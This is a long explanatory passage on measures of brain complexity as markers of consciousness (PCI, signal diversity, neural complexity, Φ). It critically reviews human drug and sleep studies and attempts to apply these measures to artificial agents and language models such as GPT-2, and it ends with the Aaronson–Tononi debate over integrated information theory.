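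"Complexity" is also a flexible term. The review's list includes a study by Dheer and colleagues that linked impaired consciousness in temporal lobe seizures to *enhanced* mutual information. One can count this as low complexity because tightly coupled regions share a lot of information but have few distinct states. But if a rise in one measure and a fall in another can both count as a loss of complexity, the agreement is less surprising. The review also excluded animal studies, some of which have had mixed results. In rats, *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information* found that the anaesthetics propofol and sevoflurane reduced signal diversity but increased some measures of integrated information.

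### Why noise scores highest

Random noise gets the highest possible score on measures of signal diversity. Shuffling a random sequence produces another random sequence, so its normalised Lempel–Ziv complexity is about 1. Because each signal's threshold is its own average, faint static from a loose electrode would score as high as strong static. Averaging removes most noise from PCI, but a spontaneous recording has no repeated event to average over.

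Phase randomisation does not solve this problem either, because random noise with a given mixture of fast and slow waves is already about as irregular as its phase-randomised version. The ratio of their diversity scores is therefore also close to 1. The correction rules out slower waves as the full explanation for a change in diversity, but it cannot show that the activity came from interacting neurons.

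Farnes, Juel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* that a brain in which independent noise drove every neuron would get the maximum score, though it seems unlikely to be conscious. The problem is especially serious for single-channel complexity, the measure that increases most consistently on psychedelics, because the activity of one channel does not show whether regions interact. Sarasso and colleagues likewise criticize single-channel measures in general for assuming integration.

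Some researchers reduce the problem by subtracting the average of neighbouring electrodes from each signal, which removes activity that the electrodes share but leaves independent noise. Others use measures that require activity in different regions to be related. By the review's count, 133 of the 182 studies estimated both integration and differentiation in some way, so the objection applies most directly to the other 49. Measures of integration can also mislead if a shared source drives several regions at once.

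The objection also matters more for high values than for low ones. Both noise and complexity raise signal diversity, so a low value suggests that a brain has little of either. The decreases in signal diversity in deep sleep and under propofol are therefore easier to interpret than the increases on psychedelics.

### A test with low-dose ketamine

Psychedelics should raise both PCI and signal diversity if they make the brain's interactions more complex, but only signal diversity if they just make activity more irregular. Farnes and colleagues expected ketamine to raise PCI. They measured PCI and signal diversity in ten healthy volunteers before and during an infusion that altered the volunteers' experience but left them awake. In each condition, they delivered 300 magnetic pulses and separately recorded two minutes of spontaneous EEG with eyes open and two minutes with eyes closed.

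Mean PCI did not change significantly under ketamine (0.53 before, 0.55 during), while the Lempel–Ziv complexity and both coalition entropies of spontaneous activity increased. A later study of psilocybin, *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, had a similar result. Psilocybin increased the diversity of spontaneous activity with eyes closed, and the response to the TMS pulse changed without becoming more or less complex. Since psilocybin and ketamine act on different receptors, the difference between the two kinds of measure is probably not specific to one drug.

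These results show that signal diversity cannot simply replace PCI, even though both fall in deep sleep and under propofol. They don't prove that the extra diversity is noise. Farnes and colleagues suggest that ketamine may increase differentiation while weakening the connections between regions, so that the two effects cancel out in PCI. Averaging responses across pulses could also hide an increase if the responses varied more on ketamine.

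The study was also small. Only ten of the 34 people recruited completed the experiment, mainly because the researchers needed volunteers with strong, clean responses to the pulse. The difference in PCI has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.07, so a modest increase is still possible. Everyone knew when the drug was being given, and the ketamine session always came second.

### Does more complex mean more conscious?

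Schartner and colleagues concluded that signal diversity is higher in psychedelic states than in normal wakefulness. If signal diversity measures how conscious someone is, a person on LSD is more conscious than a sober one. The researchers were cautious about calling these states a higher level of consciousness, but did describe them as an elevated level "as measured by neural signal diversity".

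Closing one's eyes is a problem for this view. In Farnes and colleagues' volunteers, it lowered Lempel–Ziv complexity by 0.02, while ketamine raised it by only 0.01. Closing the eyes also changed the coalition entropies more than ketamine did. Few people would say that someone becomes less conscious by closing their eyes, and PCI stays the same when they do.

Meditation may be a similar case. Sarasso and colleagues report that the few available studies found that spontaneous brain activity was less complex during meditation, while the response to magnetic pulses remained complex. Some meditators describe states of vivid awareness with no thoughts or perceptions. Researchers have not yet compared both kinds of measure in the same people during such a state. If spontaneous complexity were low, it would be a poor guide to how conscious they were.

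Farnes and colleagues propose that PCI reflects the brain's capacity for consciousness, while signal diversity reflects how complex the content of experience is at the time. This would explain the effect of closing the eyes, which removes most visual content without reducing the capacity for experience. It would also explain why the measures agree in sleep and anaesthesia, where capacity and content usually decline together.

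But the volunteers' reports give this proposal little support. If diversity reflected content, people who saw more vivid images should have had larger increases. With eyes closed, those who reported more imagery tended to have smaller increases, though not significantly so. The only significant correlation was with anxiety, and it could easily be due to chance because the researchers tested dozens of correlations.

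Another response is to reject a single scale. Both groups cite Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen, who argue that conscious states differ along several dimensions. One dimension might be how much a person grasps about an object, whether only its colour or also its purpose. A drug could make someone's imagery more vivid but their thinking less clear, and no single number would describe both changes. This seems the most reasonable reading of the psychedelic results. They show that brain activity becomes more varied, and perhaps that some aspects of experience do too, but not that a person becomes more conscious overall.

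### Estimating the response to a pulse without giving one

Some researchers have tried to combine the convenience of spontaneous recordings with the advantages of stimulation. In *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025) began with a simulated brain, a network of regions connected according to a map of real brain wiring. They varied the strength of the connections and the amount of noise. For each combination, they stimulated one region at a time, measured the complexity of the whole network's response over the next ten seconds, and kept the highest value.

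They also ran the model without stimulation. Its spontaneous activity contained the most cascades, in which many regions become active together, around one combination of settings that they call the working point. They argue that this working point links the complexity of the brain's resting activity with the complexity of its responses to stimulation. If so, the right measure of spontaneous activity could indicate how the brain would respond to a pulse.

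They then tested four measures of spontaneous activity on earlier recordings of people who were awake or under propofol, xenon or ketamine. The best was "fluidity", which is high when the pattern of correlations between regions keeps changing. It perfectly separated the waking and ketamine recordings from the propofol and xenon recordings, as PCI did. This is promising because fluidity, unlike signal diversity, depends on relations between regions. But fluidity was the best of four candidates on one set of recordings, so it needs testing on new people. Marcello Massimini, one of the developers of PCI, is a co-author.

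Another of the four measures, the size of the functional repertoire, estimates how many distinct patterns of activity occur, so it should be close to what Tononi and Edelman meant by differentiation. Surprisingly, it mainly separated people who had received an anaesthetic from those who had not. All but one of the people under ketamine had a small repertoire, like those under propofol and xenon. As measured in this study, a smaller repertoire indicated the presence of a drug better than the absence of experience.

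The model is also highly simplified. For example, it leaves out the drop in neurons' excitability after firing, which probably contributes to OFF-periods. It can suggest why complexity at rest and complexity after stimulation might go together, but not how a particular drug or injury reduces them.

Du and Huang (2025), in *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics*, instead fitted a model to recordings from one animal, a monkey with 128 electrodes on its cortex. For each two-second segment, they adjusted the connections of an artificial network of 128 units until it could predict the signals one millisecond ahead. They then added a small constant input h to every unit in the model and measured how much the average output changed:

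χ ≈ change in average output / change in h

This ratio, the response function, was lower under anaesthesia than when the monkey was awake. During recovery it was generally between the two, although in one of four analyses it did not differ significantly from the value under anaesthesia. The fitted networks were also more chaotic under anaesthesia, meaning that small differences between two starting states grew faster. If that holds for real brains, unpredictable activity alone is not a sign of consciousness.

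The method depends on the model having the right connections, and hidden common sources or idle connections could make them wrong. Predicting a signal one millisecond ahead is also a weak test, because brain signals change little in that time. When the networks ran on their own, their activity soon diverged from the monkey's, which Du and Huang attribute to chaos. Their statistical comparisons treat segments from one monkey as separate observations, so they do not show how much the result would vary between animals.

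The response function also measures something different from PCI. Du and Huang measured the model's response after 5 and 10 milliseconds, well before PCI values for conscious and unconscious people diverge fastest. The response function averages over all the units, so it would be high if they all responded strongly in the same way. The cortex responds like this to a strong pulse in deep sleep, when PCI is low. Du and Huang suggest comparing the two measures in human recordings, and sleep would be a good place to start.

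## Computing the measures on artificial neural networks

Du and Huang fitted an artificial network to a monkey's brain activity and then studied the network. Researchers can also apply the measures to networks trained for other purposes. An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the strengths of its connections, and applies a fixed function to the total. Training adjusts the connection strengths until the network performs its task well.

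Artificial neural networks are in some ways easier to measure than brains. A researcher can record every unit, set any unit to any value and repeat a run exactly, and the formulas need no changes. But the researcher has to decide several things that anatomy and physics largely settle in a brain: what counts as a unit, how long a time step lasts, where the variation in activity comes from, what kind of pulse to give, and how large a response must be to count. Different decisions can give the same network very different scores.

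### Where a perturbation can travel

In a feedforward network, activity passes through layers of units from input to output. If a researcher disturbs a unit in the third layer, the effect can reach later layers, but not earlier ones or other units in the third layer. The effect does not carry over to the next input, because the network keeps no activity between inputs.

In a recurrent network, the units' activity at one step is part of their input at the next. A disturbance can therefore return to the unit where it began. It may die away, persist or grow, depending on the connection strengths.

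Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, generate text by repeating a feedforward computation. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to the list. Components called attention heads bring in information about earlier tokens, using "keys" and "values" that each layer stored when it processed them. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities, and that token becomes the next input.

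A pulse that a researcher gives just after layer 10 can spread in three ways:

- through the later layers, while the model processes the same token;
- through the keys and values that those later layers store, which affect the processing of later tokens, but again only above layer 10;
- through the sampled token, because a different choice changes the next input and therefore every layer.

Only the sampled token can carry an effect back to layer 10 and the layers below it. A researcher can block this route by making the model continue with the tokens it would have produced without the pulse, which will make the response smaller. If the route stays open, much of the response may occur only because the model is processing different text.

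A transformer also has no natural time step. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) counts each generated token as one step, but notes that time can be interpreted in several ways. One could instead count each layer as a step. Activity only moves forward through the layers, but each generated token is fed back as input, so the same network can look feedforward or recurrent depending on the time step.

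### The choice of units

A biological neuron is a separate cell. Researchers may merge neurons into groups, but they would not normally treat "0.7 of this neuron minus 0.7 of that one" as a unit. In an artificial network, the activity of a layer is a list of numbers, and a set of such combinations can describe it just as completely. C_N can be positive or zero depending on whether the individual neurons or these combinations are used as the units.

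Suppose two Gaussian units, x and y, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Their mutual information is

MI = −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²) = 0.74 bits

and C_N is half of that, 0.37 bits. Now describe the same activity with two new units:

u = (x + y)/√2  and  v = (x − y)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees and loses no information, since one can recover x and y from u and v. The variance of u is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the variance of v is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of x and y, which is zero. Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are independent, so u and v share no information and C_N is 0.

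The new units are the principal components of the old ones. Any set of Gaussian units has principal components, so a Gaussian layer of any size has at least one description in which C_N is zero. Conversely, two independent units with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 have a C_N of zero, and rotating them by 45 degrees raises it to 0.37 bits. Neither change affects the entropy of the whole system, only how the description divides it among the units.

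Some layers give a reason to prefer one set of axes. If a layer sets each unit's negative values to zero, rotating the axes first would change what the network computes. The residual stream of a transformer has no such preferred axes in its design. Layers take information from it and add information to it through matrices of connection strengths, so an engineer could rotate the stream, adjust all those matrices and the normalisation steps to match, and obtain a model that gives the same probabilities for every text. The two models could still have very different values of C_N, so a value for the residual stream means little unless the researcher can justify the axes.

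### Where the variation comes from

C_N also requires activity that varies. The 1994 simulations relied on noise in each unit, but a trained network in ordinary use usually has no internal noise, so the same input always produces the same activity. Researchers studying a trained network will more often vary the inputs, and the correlations will then reflect the inputs as well as the wiring.

Varied inputs are enough to give a feedforward network a positive C_N. Take two independent Gaussian inputs, a and b, each with a variance of 1, and two units in the next layer:

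h₁ = a  and  h₂ = 0.8a + 0.6b

The variance of h₂ is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its correlation with h₁ is 0.8. C_N is therefore 0.37 bits, as in the rotation example, although neither unit sends the other a signal. They are correlated because both depend on a. This common-source problem affects almost any layer, since units in the same layer usually share inputs.

C_N can change even when the connections stay the same. If the researcher repeats one input, neither unit varies and C_N is zero. If the researcher varies the inputs and adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each unit, the correlation halves to 0.4 and C_N falls to 0.06 bits.

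### A layer of a thousand units

GPT-2-medium, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a residual stream of 1,024 numbers. If each number is a unit, there are about 10³⁰⁸ subsets, too many to calculate C_N exactly. Estimating it from 100 random subsets of each size with the Gaussian formula requires about 100,000 determinants, which an ordinary computer can calculate in minutes.

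Estimating the covariances is harder. The matrix contains 524,800 different variances and covariances. If there are no more observations than units, its determinant is zero, the logarithm of the determinant is minus infinity, and the formula gives an infinite C_N. Even with many more observations, small chance correlations add up. If n units are truly independent and the researcher has N observations, where N is much larger than n, the estimate will average roughly

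n³ / (24N) nats

For 1,024 units and 100,000 observations, this comes to about 650 bits, although the true value is zero. By comparison, 1,024 exact copies of one random bit have a true C_N of 511.5 bits. A million observations would reduce the error to about 65 bits. A language model can easily generate a million tokens, whereas nobody could collect that many independent observations from one patient. But successive tokens in a text are related, so a million tokens provide fewer than a million independent observations.

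More data cannot help when one unit is an exact weighted sum of others, because the Gaussian formula then gives an infinite C_N. This includes the case where a whole network synchronises, which *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* (2016) lists as a limitation. GPT-2 regularly subtracts the average of the 1,024 numbers from each of them. After that step, any one of the numbers can be calculated from the other 1,023, so C_N for the whole layer is infinite.

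Adding a little noise makes the value finite, but the amount of noise then determines the result. Two exact copies of a Gaussian unit have a C_N of 1.4 bits if each receives independent noise with 1% of the signal's variance, and 3.1 bits if the noise has 0.01%.

In *A topological approach to neural complexity*, De Lucia, Bottaccio and colleagues present a faster algorithm that calculates C_N from a network's connections instead of its activity. The algorithm assumes that the activity is a stationary Gaussian process, but few trained networks behave like one. Barnett and colleagues also dispute the derivation.

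### Choosing a pulse and a threshold

A magnetic coil excites whatever tissue lies beneath it, and safety concerns limit the strength of the pulse. A researcher can disturb an artificial network in any layer, in any direction and by any amount. A tiny disturbance will produce a response roughly proportional to its size, whereas a very large one may push the network into states that never occur in normal use. The definition of PCI doesn't specify which disturbance is equivalent to magnetic stimulation.

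The threshold is a greater difficulty, because PCI sets it from background activity and a network without noise has none. Suppose a researcher runs a model twice on the same tokens, once with a pulse and once without. The difference between the runs is exactly zero before the pulse. Afterwards, almost every unit the pulse can reach differs at least slightly, so nearly all of them count as active under PCI's rule. A matrix containing only those units consists almost entirely of ones, which makes the entropy in PCI's formula so close to zero that the index is unreliable.

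The researcher must therefore add noise to create a background or choose a minimum size for the response. Either choice strongly affects the number and arrangement of ones in the matrix.

### A perturbation test on simulated agents

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, adapted PCI for small artificial agents, partly to test whether a more integrated design would score higher, and called the result PCI-A. The agents moved around a simulated grid and could see only a seven-by-seven area of it. In each episode of up to 32 steps, two cues appeared briefly, and the agent had to report both later. Phua trained the agents to imitate a program that always gave the right action, using 8,000 episodes for the experiment that included PCI-A.

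All the agents used the same network to process what they saw, but differed in what came after it. The feedforward agent chose each action from its current view alone. The recurrent agent had 64 recurrent units, which gave it a memory. The third agent had recurrent units and a "global workspace", a shared store whose contents are available to other parts of the system. The store had four slots of 16 numbers each. The workspace design follows global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes.

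To calculate PCI-A, Phua injected a pulse of noise into the workspace, recorded its later states, turned them into zeros and ones, and compressed the result with a program similar to the file compressor gzip. A larger compressed file meant a more complex response. The scores are averages over 20 agents per design, each trained from a different random starting point.

| Agent | PCI-A (mean ± standard deviation) |
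|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
| Recurrent | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| With a global workspace | 0.33 ± 0.02 |

If tighter coupling between parts raised PCI-A, the workspace agent should have scored highest. It scored less than half as much as either of the others. Phua suggests three explanations, which could all be true at once:

1. Many units depend on the same broadcast contents, so their activity is redundant and compresses well.
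2. The workspace and the normalisation of its activity pull the agent back towards a few stable patterns after a disturbance.
3. The simpler agents score high because their activity is disorderly, especially when the pulse disrupts their behaviour.

The first explanation is plausible and matches the way PCI falls when a strong pulse makes the sleeping cortex respond uniformly. The second is harder to reconcile with another of Phua's results, in which adding noise only 4% as large as the workspace's normal activity reduced the agent's accuracy at the reporting steps from 100% to 75%. Noise that arrives just before the agent acts may not have time to fade, but it isn't obvious that an agent so easily disrupted is stable.

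The design of the task gives some support to the third explanation. In an earlier experiment with the same task, the cues reached the agents only through the workspace. The feedforward and recurrent agents had no workspace, so they could not receive the cues. They chose the right action only 16% and 15% of the time, while guessing among the seven possible actions would give 14%. If Phua kept this arrangement when measuring PCI-A, only one of the three agents compared could do the task.

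The design also has more basic problems. Phua describes the pulse and the recording only for the workspace, so it is unclear what was pulsed or recorded in the two agents without one. The feedforward agent is especially puzzling because nothing inside it can carry a disturbance from one step to the next. A pulse could affect its later activity only by changing an action, which would change what the agent saw next. Its score of 0.84 must therefore largely reflect the variety of its surroundings, or of its ordinary responses to them.

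PCI-A also has no significance threshold. Phua compressed the recorded states themselves, so the score includes activity that the perturbation did not cause. In this respect PCI-A is closer to the signal diversity of a spontaneous recording than to PCI, and noise can raise it in the same way.

The slots may also have lowered the workspace agent's score simply because their contents rarely changed. A slot keeps its contents until the agent writes to it, and Phua notes that writing was infrequent and that the slots rarely filled up. Most of the recorded values would then have stayed the same for many steps, and long runs of identical digits compress well whether or not the system is integrated. A recurrent unit, by contrast, can change at every step. The size of the recordings could also matter, since a compressed file contains some fixed overhead, and Phua does not explain how a file size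 became a score between 0 and 1.

Phua interprets the result as a warning against applying PCI to engineered systems without checking how it behaves there, not as a refutation of PCI in people. That conclusion is sound, but the experiment provides little evidence about integration. A better test would record the same recurrent units in every agent, run each episode with and without the pulse, and analyse only the difference between the two runs.

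Phua also tried subtracting an agent's PCI-A on incorrect trials from its PCI-A on correct ones, to reduce the influence of disorderly failures. The difference added little to a measure of how widely information spread across the workspace. That measure alone explained about 15% of the variation in how badly agents coped with unfamiliar conditions, and the two together explained about 17%.

### A "consciousness index" applied to GPT-2

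Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, measured the activity of GPT-2-medium as it generated text, without perturbing it. They recorded 32 randomly chosen components of the residual stream at each of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10 of the model's 24. Each run lasted 256 tokens, producing 128 signals of 256 time steps, which they analysed much like an EEG.

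Their index, Ψ′, is the average of two scores:

- **Persistence.** The Hurst exponent of a signal is 0.5 if its fluctuations are unrelated over time and higher if they tend to continue in the same direction. The score is highest when the average exponent is 0.7, a value that they describe as typical of an awake brain.
- **Metastability.** At each token, they calculated how closely the signals' slow waves were in step, on a scale from 0 to 1. Metastability is the standard deviation of this value over time, so it is high if the signals keep moving in and out of step.

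They standardised both scores across all 75 runs before averaging them. A Ψ′ of zero is therefore the average for this set of runs, and the value for one condition depends on which other conditions the study included.

The researchers compared five conditions, with 15 runs each. In one, they prompted the model to reason, for example to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. In another, they prompted it to repeat a word or phrase over and over. In the other three, they used the reasoning prompts again but made the choice of tokens much more random, removed 12 of the 16 attention heads from each of four late layers, or added noise to the connection strengths in those layers.

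| Condition | Hurst exponent | Metastability | Ψ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning prompts, noisy connections | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.19 |
| Reasoning prompts, attention heads removed | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| Reasoning prompts, very random choice of tokens | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.19 |
| Repetition prompts | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.58 |

Reasoning prompts gave the highest value, as Ugail and Howard had predicted. But after they corrected for the number of comparisons, reasoning differed significantly only from the very random text. They report a test statistic of 2.48 for reasoning against repetition, but the averages and standard errors in their table imply about 7.9, so there seems to be a mistake in either the table or the test.

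The metastability values are not evidence of coordination. For 128 signals with random, unrelated phases, the expected metastability is 0.463/√128, or about 0.041. The value for the reasoning prompts is the same, and the other conditions are within 0.002 of it. The signals may still have influenced one another, but these values do not show it. Ugail and Howard call the other half of the index, the Hurst exponent, "hierarchical integration", but it describes each signal separately, so it cannot show influence between signals either.

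The damaged models show why it matters where a perturbation can travel. The damage was in layers 20 to 23, but all the recordings came from block 10 or below. The recorded blocks had the same connection strengths in every condition, and the damage could affect them only by changing the sampled tokens. Those blocks would produce exactly the same activity in the intact model if it were given the damaged model's text. Comparing the index across conditions therefore meant comparing five kinds of text processed by the same lower part of the network.

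Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the damage could affect their recordings only indirectly, and they recommend recording the damaged layers too. Using blocks 1 and 4 alone, they obtained a higher Ψ′ for the model with missing attention heads (0.44) than for the intact one (0.20). They also note that the conditions differed in several ways, including the text's predictability. "Reasoning" refers to the task requested in the prompts, and they did not test whether Ψ′ was related to the quality of GPT-2's answers.

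The index comes from an earlier paper by Ugail and Howard, *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness Using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability* (2025), where they called it a consciousness index. That version had a third component, for the relation between slow and fast brain waves, which they left out for GPT-2 because 256 tokens were too few to estimate it reliably. They tested the original index mostly on synthetic EEG signals for nine states, such as wakefulness, dreaming, anaesthesia and seizures. They chose the weights of the three components to separate the conscious states from those with reduced consciousness.

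The clear separation is unsurprising because the researchers had built the differences into the signals. Some of the ranking was odd. In the example values, the simulated minimally conscious state scored 0.29, below anaesthesia at 0.32 and non-REM sleep at 0.42. The researchers also checked the index on real EEG, but only with two channels from one healthy person on one night. It was highest in wakefulness, lower in REM sleep and lowest in non-REM sleep.

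The setting for the Hurst exponent also changed between the papers. In the simulations, the persistence score peaked at an exponent of about 0.36 and was almost zero at 0.81, the value for non-REM sleep. With that setting, GPT-2's exponent of 0.72 on the reasoning prompts would have scored close to zero instead of near the maximum. Whether the model resembles an awake brain on this component therefore depends on a setting the researchers chose. In their 2026 paper, they say that Ψ′ does not measure consciousness in artificial systems.

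### Synergy between attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues chose their units more carefully, using attention heads, which are separate components in a transformer's design. Each head outputs a list of numbers at each token, and they reduced this list to its size, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Rotating the axes does not change this size, so the measure avoids the problem that affects C_N in the residual stream. But it discards most of what a head contributes, because two outputs with the same size count as the same state even if they point in opposite directions.

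Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues estimated how much information about the next state of each pair of heads was available from either head alone, and how much only from both together. These quantities extend the redundancy and synergy discussed earlier over time, measuring redundancy that stayed redundant from one token to the next and synergy that stayed synergistic. They recorded 100-token answers to six kinds of prompts, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one person comforts another. They then ranked the heads by each quantity and took the difference between each head's two ranks.

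Heads in the middle layers tended to have relatively more synergy, and heads in the early and late layers relatively more redundancy. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and in a DeepSeek model where the units were components called experts instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, whose developers published copies from many stages of training, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually. The architecture was the same throughout, so learning must have produced the pattern.

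The researchers also switched off heads in order of synergy, starting with the most synergistic, and this changed the models' predictions more than switching off heads in random order. They gave the damaged model the text that the intact one had produced, so the difference came from the processing itself and not from the sampled tokens. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also reduced accuracy on a mathematics test more than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones.

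This is better evidence than Ψ′ provides, because it connects a measure of information with what the components do. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare their results with findings in human brains, where synergy is highest in regions far from the senses and from the control of movement. But they ranked the heads only within each model. The ranks show where synergy is concentrated, but they cannot show whether one model has more of it than another or serve as an overall score for a network. The method also considers only pairs of heads, and two heads can be statistically related because both depend on the same residual stream.

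### Estimates of Φ from generated text

An exact calculation of Φ is feasible for something like the evolved agents with 12 units, but not for a language model. Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, therefore applied the formulas of IIT to a much smaller system that they derived from a model's output, following a method from a 2025 study by Li:

1. Take the list of numbers that represents each token of an answer, adjusted for its relation to the prompt.
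2. Reduce each list to a few principal components and treat these as the units.
3. Set each unit to 1 if it is above the overall average and to 0 otherwise.
4. Count how often each state is followed by each other state as the text goes on, and convert the counts to probabilities.
5. Assume that every unit is connected to every other, and calculate Φ for each token.

They used the result as a reward in further training. Training with Φ itself worked poorly, so they switched to "intrinsic information", an earlier step in the IIT calculation that measures how specifically a state determines its causes and effects but does not test for integration. With careful tuning, the trained model gave answers up to 31% shorter on tasks outside its training data, at roughly the same accuracy.

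IIT requires probabilities obtained by putting the system into each of its possible states, but Akbari and colleagues based the probabilities in step 4 only on states that occurred in a text. Ten units, for example, would have 1,024 possible states, but a 500-token answer would contain only 499 transitions. Most states would never occur, and many of the others would occur only once. A state that occurs once has a single recorded successor, so it appears to determine the next state perfectly. This raises its intrinsic information and may partly explain why the reward favoured short answers.

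The choice of units is also a problem. Principal components are uncorrelated with one another at any given moment, so C_N is zero when it is computed on them for Gaussian activity. Φ depends on how states follow one another, so it need not be zero for these components, but it would probably change if the researchers chose different axes. The units also describe a sequence of tokens, whereas IIT is about causal connections, which would have to be in the system that produced the tokens. Akbari and colleagues do not claim that a high score makes a language model conscious. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, describes the results of such attempts so far as "negative or inconclusive".

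## What a high value in an artificial network would show

Suppose a researcher settles on the units, time step and pulse for an artificial network, measures its complexity, and gets a value as high as an awake person's. To conclude that the network is conscious, the researcher would need an argument with four premises:

1. In people, the measure tracks consciousness.
2. It does so because it tracks some property of their brains, K.
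3. When researchers compute the measure on an artificial network, it still tracks K.
4. K is sufficient for consciousness in any material.

The evidence for the first premise is good for PCI, which separated conscious from unconscious people in the group Casarotto's team used to set the cutoff, PCI\*. The evidence is weaker for other measures. Signal diversity falls in deep sleep, but it also falls when an alert person closes their eyes. Nobody has calculated IIT's Φ for a human brain, so the evidence that it tracks consciousness in people is indirect.

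### Markers and constituents

A measure can track consciousness in people without measuring what consciousness consists in. A pupil that shrinks in bright light is a good sign that a patient's brainstem works, but a camera whose aperture narrows in bright light has no brainstem. The pupil's response is a marker, informative only in bodies where the brainstem normally controls the pupil. Molecular motion is what heat consists in, so physicists can use it to compare the temperatures of a gas and a steel bar. A high PCI in an artificial network would be evidence of consciousness only if consciousness consists in K, as heat consists in molecular motion.

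The human data do not establish what K is, because several things change together when someone falls into dreamless sleep. Areas of the cortex no longer influence one another in varied ways, neurons fall silent in OFF-periods, and information no longer spreads through the whole cortex. Any of these changes could explain both the low PCI and the loss of experience. In an artificial network, these changes need not occur together. For example, an ordinary computer has no OFF-periods, so if PCI works in people because it detects OFF-periods, we would learn nothing new from a high value in a computer.

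Critics of IIT raise a similar problem for Φ. *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021) argues that Φ measures how effectively a differentiated network spreads information throughout itself, and that Tononi is wrong to equate this with consciousness. *The Problem with Phi* (2015) questions his claim that IIT has empirical support by constructing a trivial alternative theory. Even if these critics are right, Φ could be a useful marker of consciousness in patients, provided that conscious brains need efficient communication.

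### Simple systems with high scores

Some very simple devices get the highest possible Lempel–Ziv score. One of them, which engineers use to generate random-looking numbers, has 20 memory cells in a row and a single XOR gate. At each step, every cell passes its digit to the next, the last cell outputs its digit, and the first cell receives the XOR of the digits in two of the cells. With the right choice of those two cells, the output repeats only after 1,048,575 digits, and no stretch of 20 digits occurs twice before then. A Lempel–Ziv pattern can therefore be at most 20 digits long, so the output contains at least 52,429 patterns, about as many as a random sequence of the same length.

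Measuring the response to a disturbance does not solve the problem. If a researcher flips one cell and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run, the differences follow the same rule as the output, so they are just as irregular. PCI's formula would again give a value of about 1. The opposite error is also possible, since Phua's most tightly coupled agents had the lowest scores.

Φ should be low for this device, because cutting the row in the middle breaks only a few connections. But *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, showed that simple systems can have a high Φ. A small version of his example has four units, each holding a number from 0 to 10. At every step, two of the units take the sum of all four numbers. The other two take the first number, plus twice the second, four times the third and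 eight times the fourth. All four keep only the remainder after division by 11.

The weakest division separates the two pairs. Each pair can put the other into 11 equally likely states, which is 3.46 bits in each direction, so Φ is 6.9 bits. This is half the information the four units can hold, and the proportion stays the same in Aaronson's larger versions. He calculates that a system with about 10¹⁴ units would have a higher Φ than any plausible estimate for the human brain. Yet the system would only evaluate a polynomial, as the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs do.

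Aaronson argues that engineers could get a similar result with real logic gates, each connected to as few as three others. This is his reply to the objection that the calculation is abstract, whereas IIT applies to physical parts. The engineers would have to wire the gates as an expander graph, in which every group of gates connects to a larger group, so no part of the network is nearly isolated. They could also feed the outputs back in as inputs if someone objects that signals in such a network travel in only one direction.

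### Tononi's reply

Tononi accepted that such a network would be conscious. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson quotes his reply and reports that Tononi said even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. The grid's Φ grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates, so a million gates would have about ten times the Φ of ten thousand. In a single line of gates, Φ stays small however long the line is.

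Tononi argued that common sense is a poor test of a scientific theory, since it once led people to believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. He said a theory of consciousness should instead explain established facts, such as why consciousness depends on the cortex and not the cerebellum. To make the conscious grid seem less strange, he argued that the experience of looking at a blank wall has a rich structure, because every point is to the left or right of others, above or below them, and near or far. He thinks the causal relations in a grid create this experience of space.

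Aaronson answered that clear cases give the word "consciousness" its meaning. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, people would conclude that the thermometer was faulty. He also pointed out that looking at a rope gives an experience of ordered points, just as looking at a wall does, yet under IIT a line of gates is not conscious. In another post, *Integrated Information Theory*, he added that he objects to IIT because its choice of which simple systems are conscious seems arbitrary, not because it attributes some consciousness to a grid.

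His most effective point is that Tononi cannot rely on neuroscientists' judgement that a conscious cerebellum is implausible while rejecting the same kind of judgement about a grid. People who lose their cerebellum remain conscious, but this shows only that it does not contribute to the consciousness they report. It might have an experience of its own. This argument does not prove that the grid is unconscious, but it weakens the indirect evidence for Φ. It also means that anyone who accepts a high Φ as proof of consciousness in an artificial network must accept it for a grid too.

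It is also unclear what a higher value would mean in such a system. In Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, a critic of IIT asks what it could mean for a grid to have ten times as much consciousness as a person. The grid presumably would not have ten times as many experiences or hear sounds ten times as loud.

### Whether the material matters

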